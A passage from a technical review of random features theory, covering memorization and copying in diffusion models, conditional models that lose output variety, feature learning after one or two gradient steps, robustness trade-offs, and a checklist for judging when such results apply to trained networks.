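Urfin and colleagues then used the eigenvalues to prevent copying. They trained a U-Net on 256 CelebA faces and added a ridge penalty equal to the n-th largest eigenvalue, which damps only the slow components. Over 10,000 steps, about half the images from the unpenalized network were copies. The penalized network produced none, and its test loss was no worse. This U-Net learned its features, so the slow components matter beyond models with fixed features. However, the method requires tracking the eigenvalues throughout training, which is feasible for 256 images but would take a lot of computation for millions.

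Early stopping also depends on the training algorithm. Bonnaire and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but most diffusion models are trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. On synthetic data, Adam also produced two separate times, but both came after far fewer steps.

### Data on low-dimensional surfaces

Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. Researchers often describe them as lying near a surface of much lower dimension D, which should make them easier to learn. To test this, *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models* (George and Macris, 2026) generates each example by multiplying D hidden Gaussian variables by a fixed random matrix to get d pixels, then applying the same function to every pixel. The surface is flat if this function is the identity and curved otherwise.

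For flat surfaces, the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to D instead of d, because the perfect fit is wrong only along the surface. In the perpendicular directions, all the training examples have the same coordinates, so moving a noisy image towards the nearest example correctly brings it back to the surface. When the surface has few dimensions, copying therefore causes errors in only a few directions, and the total error can even fall for a while as p grows beyond n. For much wider models, the error along the surface dominates and the total error rises again.

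The range of widths with falling error began to disappear when a quadratic term supplied only 5% of each pixel's variance. The random features model treats the nonlinear part of the data much like independent noise in all d directions, so the data are effectively no longer low-dimensional. This weakness may be specific to diffusion models with fixed features, since a network that learns its features might adapt to the curved surface. *Denoising Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) takes another approach for flat surfaces and limits the rank of the model's output.

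### Conditional models lose variety

Most users want an image that matches a caption, or a sharp version of a blurred photograph. A conditional diffusion model receives the caption or blurred photograph, called the condition, together with the noisy image. In a typical training set, nearly every condition appears with only one image, so a model that fits the training data perfectly returns that image for that condition, whatever the noise. For a new condition, a good model should return many different images that all match it.

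Kim and Lee tested whether wide models do so. In *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the image is Gaussian and the condition reveals part of it, either as a noisy version of every coordinate or as an exact view of some of the coordinates. The random features model takes both the noisy image and the condition as inputs. They split its test error into two parts:

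- The error in the conditional mean measures how far the model's average output for a condition is from the true average image.
- The residual error measures how well the model reproduces the variation around that average.

When the condition was informative, the total test error had the usual peak near p = n, then fell because the error in the conditional mean fell. The residual error rose or levelled off, and the variety of the outputs dropped well below its true value. Kim and Lee call this "malign generalization". At infinite width, the model predicts the average image exactly as well as ridge regression of the image on the condition, and its outputs have zero variety.

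Suppose the condition is a person's height and the "image" is their weight. The training set contains one weight for each height, say 70 kg for someone 175 cm tall. The model is trained to output 70 kg for many noisy versions of this weight, so it learns to ignore the noisy weight and rely on the height. In a random features model, the linear part responds to the noisy weight in the same way at all inputs, so the model also ignores it for a new person. If we sampled ten weights for someone 180 cm tall, the model would give the same average weight each time.

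At the training conditions, more informative conditions lead to copying at smaller widths. Kim and Lee measure copying by the training loss, which is low when the output for a condition is close to its training image. In the limit of many examples and features, the loss in each direction of the image is

(1 − s)·ρ·v / (s + (1 − s)·ρ·v),

where s is the noise level, v is the variance that the condition leaves unexplained in that direction, and ρ is the share of the training data that the model has not yet fitted. This share depends on p/n, the noise level and the activation, but not on the condition. With s = 0.02 and ρ = 0.1, the loss is 0.83 for a direction about which the condition reveals nothing (v = 1) and 0.33 if it explains 90% of the variance.

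Part of this effect is unavoidable. If a condition determines most of an image, every correct answer resembles the training image, and even an ideal model has a low training loss. When the condition reveals some coordinates exactly, the ratio of the training loss to the ideal model's loss does not depend on how many coordinates it reveals. In that case, the extra copying comes entirely from the information in the condition. With a noisy condition, the ratio falls, from 0.85 to 0.40 in the example above, so the model also fits more of what the condition does not determine.

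Simulations with input dimension d = 256 and n = 32d matched the formulas closely. Kim and Lee also ran the whole generation process with random features models at d = 64. As width increased, the outputs became less varied, and the error in the mean peaked near p = n and then fell. Copying began at smaller widths when the conditions were more informative, but none of the outputs for new conditions were copies.

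They then trained U-Nets to sharpen faces from CelebA, using 32,768 greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels and conditions of 8 × 8, 4 × 4 or 2 × 2 pixels. With 8 × 8 conditions, the wide networks copied the original when given the condition of a training image. Given a new condition, they produced a new face that fitted it, but four samples for the same condition were nearly identical. With 2 × 2 conditions, the faces varied and copying was rare at all widths. At the largest width, 4.5% of the samples for training conditions and 1.9% of those for new conditions were copies. The 1.9% is probably because two different faces can easily share nearly the same four grey values. In all other settings, fewer than 0.2% of the samples for new conditions were copies.

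These networks were trained for 200,000 steps, and some copied heavily. The U-Nets of Bonnaire and colleagues, trained without conditions on the same number of images, showed almost no overfitting after 11 million steps. The step counts are not directly comparable if the training algorithms differ, but the contrast suggests that an informative condition can make a model start copying much earlier in training. Nobody has yet derived the two training times for conditional models.

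### What Gaussian data and a fixed noise level leave out

The correct denoising function for Gaussian data is linear, so a model only needs to learn a linear function. Faces have eyes, edges and hair, which a linear function cannot describe and a random features model cannot learn in the proportional limit. Theories that use this limit can therefore show when a model starts to copy its training data, but not how much fine detail it can learn first. The polynomial results of Urfin and colleagues include the higher-degree parts of the denoising function, but they still assume a fixed kernel.

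The random features theories also treat each noise level as a separate problem with its own model. A real diffusion model uses one network for all noise levels, so what it learns at high noise can affect its output at low noise. A small error at one noise level can carry over to the next step of generation. The calculations bound the final error by adding up the errors at all levels, but they do not follow an image through the whole process. The simulations and U-Net experiments do follow it, and their results agree with the theory on the direction of each effect, though not on exact thresholds. For U-Nets, the number of parameters at which copying begins depends on the architecture and the images, and is not simply n.

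Kim and Lee feed the condition into the network alongside the noisy image, while text-to-image models usually pass it to many layers through attention, a mechanism that weighs the parts of a caption against the parts of an image. Large training sets also contain the same picture or caption many times, and earlier studies have linked copying to these duplicates. The theories assume independent examples, so they do not predict how much removing duplicates would reduce copying.

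## Do the answers hold for networks that learn their features?

The main objection to using a random features model as a stand-in for deep learning is that its first layer stays at its random starting values, while ordinary training changes every layer. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) calls random features "fundamentally limited" for this reason. In the proportional limit, the model captures only the linear part of the target, however wide it is.

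### A target with one hidden direction

The two kinds of model differ most on a target of the form f(x) = g(u·x), where u is an unknown direction and g an unknown function of one variable. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) compares how many examples they need when g is a polynomial of degree q and x has dimension d. Kernel methods and NTK regression need about d^q examples, while a two-layer network that also trains its first layer needs about d times a power of log d.

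With d = 1,000 and a cubic g, a kernel method needs a billion examples, compared with some thousands for a trained network. Random weights treat all directions alike, so the kernel method has to estimate all of the roughly 167 million coefficients of a general cubic polynomial in 1,000 variables. The target depends only on the 1,000 coordinates of u and a few numbers for g. The gap is wider if g is the activation function of a single neuron. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, cite results that one trained neuron learns such a target from about d·log d examples, or 7,000 here. The kernel's error stays above a positive constant for every sample size that is polynomial in d.

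Training has to find u first. The first gradient step moves each neuron along a sum of the training inputs weighted by their labels, so it finds u if the label y is correlated with u·x. For g(z) = z³ − 3z this correlation is zero, because the average of G⁴ − 3G² is 3 − 3 = 0 for a standard Gaussian G. But the average of y³·(u·x) is 324, so the cubed labels are correlated with u·x. A second step on the same examples can use this, because after the first step a neuron's response to an example depends on that example's label, and the next gradient then contains higher powers of the label. Lee, Oko and their co-authors trained a network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on this kind of target. With reused examples, the network reached a low test error when n was about d. With a single pass through the data, it did not find u even when n was of order d².

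Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, proved a similar result for polynomial targets with several hidden directions, under some conditions on the target. The number of first-layer steps has to grow with d to remove noise from the learned directions, but if it grows too fast, all the neurons turn towards the strongest direction.

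Fixed features can work better on real data. Ghorbani and colleagues studied targets that depend on only d₀ of the d input coordinates, where those d₀ are typically s times as large as the others. A kernel method then behaves as if the input dimension were the larger of d₀ and d/s². With d = 10,000 and d₀ = 100, learning the quadratic part of the target takes about 100 million examples if all coordinates have the same size, and about 10,000 if the relevant ones are ten times larger. Photographs resemble the second case, since most of their variance lies in the smooth, large-scale patterns that also determine the label. On Fashion-MNIST, random features, NTK regression and a trained two-layer network had comparable accuracy. Adding noise to the fine detail of the images rapidly reduced the accuracy of the fixed-feature methods, but affected the trained network much less.

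The gap in test error carries over to stability. Removing a training example from an interpolating model changes its output at that example, and the average squared change equals the test error of the model trained without the example, whether or not the features are fixed. Suppose the cubic target above is scaled to variance 1 and has no label noise, with d = 1,000 and n = 100,000. A wide random features model is then on its first plateau and learns none of the target, so the average squared change is about 1. For a network that has found u and fits the labels, the output barely changes. Random features can therefore greatly overstate how much a trained network depends on single examples.

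### What one gradient step changes

Long training of the first layer is hard to analyse, so theorists have studied a single step. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) take one gradient step on V, freeze it again, and fit the second layer by ridge regression on fresh examples. In the proportional limit, they prove that the step changes V by nearly a rank-one matrix. Every neuron's weights move along the same direction, Xᵀy, which is an estimate of the linear part of the target. Each neuron moves by an amount proportional to its starting weight in the second layer.

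With a small gradient step, each neuron's input changes by only about 1/√(width). Gaussian equivalence still holds, and the test error improves but never falls below that of the best linear function of x. The improvement vanishes as the width becomes much larger than d. With a step larger by a factor of √(width), each neuron's input changes by an amount of order one, and Gaussian equivalence no longer holds.

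The erf activation gives an example of how the large step helps. Suppose the step turns a neuron's input into G + √3·(u·x), where G is random and differs between neurons. The average of erf(G + √3·(u·x)) over G is exactly erf(u·x), so an average over suitable neurons reproduces the target erf(u·x). Ba and colleagues prove that the test error for this target falls like d/n. They stress that this works only for certain pairs of activation and target.

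Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, found a modified equivalence that holds after the large step. Let κ be the projection of the input onto the learned direction. The features then behave like

μ0(κ) + μ1(κ)·Vx + μ*(κ)·w,

with V the random part of the weights and w independent noise. This is the old formula with coefficients that depend on κ. Since μ0(κ) is a curve, the model can fit nonlinear functions along the learned direction, while in all other directions it remains linear. (The correction by Wen and colleagues for the quadratic regime likewise singles out one direction and keeps the rest Gaussian.)

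The accuracy of the learned direction depends on how many examples the gradient step uses. For the target tanh(u·x), the formula of Cui and colleagues predicts a correlation of 0.56 with u for d/2 examples, 0.84 for 2.5d and 0.95 for 10d. The correlation is zero for a target without a linear part. Cui and colleagues derived the test error with the replica method and replaced part of the updated weights with random ones, so the result is not proved. The predicted error curves still closely follow those of the actual network.

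Moniri and Hassani review step sizes between these two. If the step grows like width^a, the network gains another polynomial degree along the learned direction at a = 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, so Gaussian equivalence fails in stages. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step*, a 2025 paper, extends the conditional form of the equivalence to inputs from a mixture of Gaussian clusters.

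A single gradient step finds only one direction, so Moniri and Hassani analysed a second step. If the two step sizes grow like width^a and width^b, the second step adds ⌊b/(1/2 − a)⌋ directions to the first-layer weights, which is two for a = 0.3 and b = 0.45. For targets without a linear part, these directions can matter if both steps use the same examples, but not if the second step uses fresh ones. The experiment on the cubic target is consistent with the result for fresh examples.

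These calculations extend random features theory to a network that has learned a few directions, but they cover only training and test error, not the network's sensitivity or the number of parameters an attacker would need.

### A direct test for robustness

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, compared robustness with and without feature learning. Their inputs are standard Gaussian, and the target is quadratic, f(x) = xᵀBx minus its average, where B is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The width is proportional to d and the data are unlimited, so label noise has no effect. They use two measures:

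- The relative test error is the test error divided by that of a model that always outputs zero.
- The relative steepness is the average squared gradient of the model divided by that of the target. A smaller value means a more robust model.

The setting and its test errors come from *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019). A fully trained network with activation z² learns the eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues, one per neuron. Its relative steepness is the fraction of the sum of squared eigenvalues that comes from these eigenvectors, and its relative test error is the remaining fraction.

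A random features model can't learn its directions. For extremely wide models, the relative steepness is the squared alignment between B and the covariance matrix of the random weights, and the relative test error is one minus this squared alignment. If the weights have no preferred direction, the squared alignment is (sum of B's eigenvalues)² / (d × sum of their squares).

The table shows the test errors given by the formulas when half of B's eigenvalues are 3 and half are 1. All three models use the activation z², shifted to average zero in the random features model.

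| Model | Relative test error, width d/2 | Width 2d | Extremely wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained network | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| NTK regression | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Random features | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

At all of these widths, the fully trained network has no error on the target (u·x)², and random features have a relative error of 1.

Dohmatob and Bietti found that the two measures add up to 1 for the fully trained network, for very wide random features models, and for NTK regression when all eigenvalues of B are equal. They present this as a trade-off, in which robustness can only get worse when test error improves. The trade-off is close to an identity in this setting, because the average squared gradient of a centred quadratic function of Gaussian inputs is exactly twice the variance of its output. A least-squares fit splits the target's variance into a part it captures, which is the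 steepness, and a part it misses, which is the test error, so the two must add up to 1 for quadratic models.

The random features model is thus more robust here only because it has learned less of the target, and a model that always outputs zero would be even more robust. As the fully trained network gets wider, its steepness rises to that of the target and stays there. The sensitivity that Bombari and colleagues found in random features models is a different effect. It comes from fitting noisy labels exactly and disappears with unlimited data.

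Dohmatob and Bietti also studied lazy training, in which the network stays close to its starting weights and its output is the starting output plus the NTK correction. They state that a random start leaves the average test error unchanged but adds the steepness of the starting network, and they report simulations with d = 450 that match. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because the test error is zero when the width exceeds d, so the trained quadratic equals the target and must have its slope. A random start can make a network steeper if training leaves part of the starting output in place, for example because it stops early or has few examples, but then the test error should rise as well.

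### Why researchers still use random features

The usual defence of random features models is that they are tractable. Ghorbani and colleagues describe random features and NTK models in their 2019 paper as "tractable inner bounds" on neural networks. They are tractable because fitting them is linear regression, and they are inner bounds because a two-layer network can compute any function that a random features model of the same width computes, by leaving its first layer unchanged. So if a random features model can fit a target smoothly, some network can too, although training may not find it. But a trained network may still be robust even if random features models are always sensitive.

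The other defence of random features models is that their width can vary while d stays fixed, which plain linear regression does not allow. The width of a trained two-layer network can also vary this way, but the exact results for such networks cover only one or two training steps, or special cases such as the quadratic target.

Some of the earlier results also do not require fixed features. The universal law of robustness applies to almost any parametrized model. The privacy guarantee from clipping and noise holds for any network, and only the bound on the accuracy lost uses the random features model. Results for a trained last layer apply whenever an engineer freezes a finished network and refits its last layer on new data, because the features are then fixed.

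### How much does agreement with trained networks prove?

Trained networks have mostly behaved like random features models in the tests described so far:

- Recovering a label from an irrelevant border became harder as test accuracy rose.
- For two-layer networks and ResNets trained on ten images, reconstruction began to improve once the last layer had more than dn weights.
- Private two-layer networks on MNIST kept their accuracy up to about 10 million parameters.
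- U-Nets began to copy their training images after a time proportional to n and inversely proportional to the width.

They differed on storing exceptions, where a trained four-layer network remembered every mislabelled car and the random features model forgot many of them.

Such agreement is stronger evidence when the prediction is more precise. If a theory predicts only that a curve rises or falls, a match is weak evidence, because simpler explanations often predict the same. For instance, most models depend less on each training example as the dataset grows, whether or not they learn features.

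A match in a threshold is stronger evidence, since few other explanations would put the change at the same place. For example, in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) trained one neuron with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, on the target (u·x)². Their theory predicts that gradient descent starts to find u at n/d ≈ 6.0, and simulations with d from 1,000 to 4,000 agreed. The best known algorithms need only n/d = 0.5, so a less specific theory would not have predicted 6.0. They proved that the curvature of the training loss changes at the threshold, beyond which the loss has a downhill direction towards u. The step from this result to the outcome of long training is heuristic, but the simulations support it.

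The strongest evidence is a theory that predicts measured values without being fitted to the experiment. The test error curves of Cui and colleagues come close to this for networks trained for one gradient step. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) attempts it on a larger model, describing each layer of a Transformer language model by a random features model. A central relation of its theory mostly held to within 5%, although the quantities involved varied by several orders of magnitude across layers and training steps. For stability, privacy and robustness, tests on trained networks check at most a threshold or a scaling rule.

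### A checklist for reading a result

The table lists what to check before applying a random features result to a real network. The last column shows these checks for the finding of Iurada and colleagues that an attacker can rebuild the training inputs once p exceeds about dn.

| Question | Why it matters | Reconstruction at p ≈ dn |
|---|---|---|
| Which regime? | When n and p both grow in proportion to d, the model learns only a linear function, and p stays far below dn. | The theorem needs n at most proportional to d, and p well above dn·log²d. |
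| Which data model? | Gaussian inputs have no clusters and no preferred directions. | Inputs of known length, nearly perpendicular to each other. The attack also worked on photographs. |
| How much label noise? | Many lower bounds on sensitivity vanish without it. | None needed, because the theorem uses only the span of the features. |
| Which activation? | A zero linear or quadratic part can reverse a conclusion. | The theorem excludes the ReLU. The attack worked with it, apart from some negatives. |
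| What does the attacker know? | Knowing the weights, a label or the data distribution changes what is possible. | V, φ and the feature span in the theorem; V, φ and θ̂ in the experiments. |
| Did anyone test a trained network? | Only such a test covers feature learning. | Yes, on 10 to 100 images, with all weights and the last layer's starting weights known. |

The result passes most of these checks for small data sets. It predicts a threshold, which the random features experiments confirmed at 100 images and the trained networks roughly matched at ten. It is weakest on the attacker's knowledge and on scale, because few attackers have a network's starting weights and the trained networks tested were far wider, relative to their data, than those in ordinary use.
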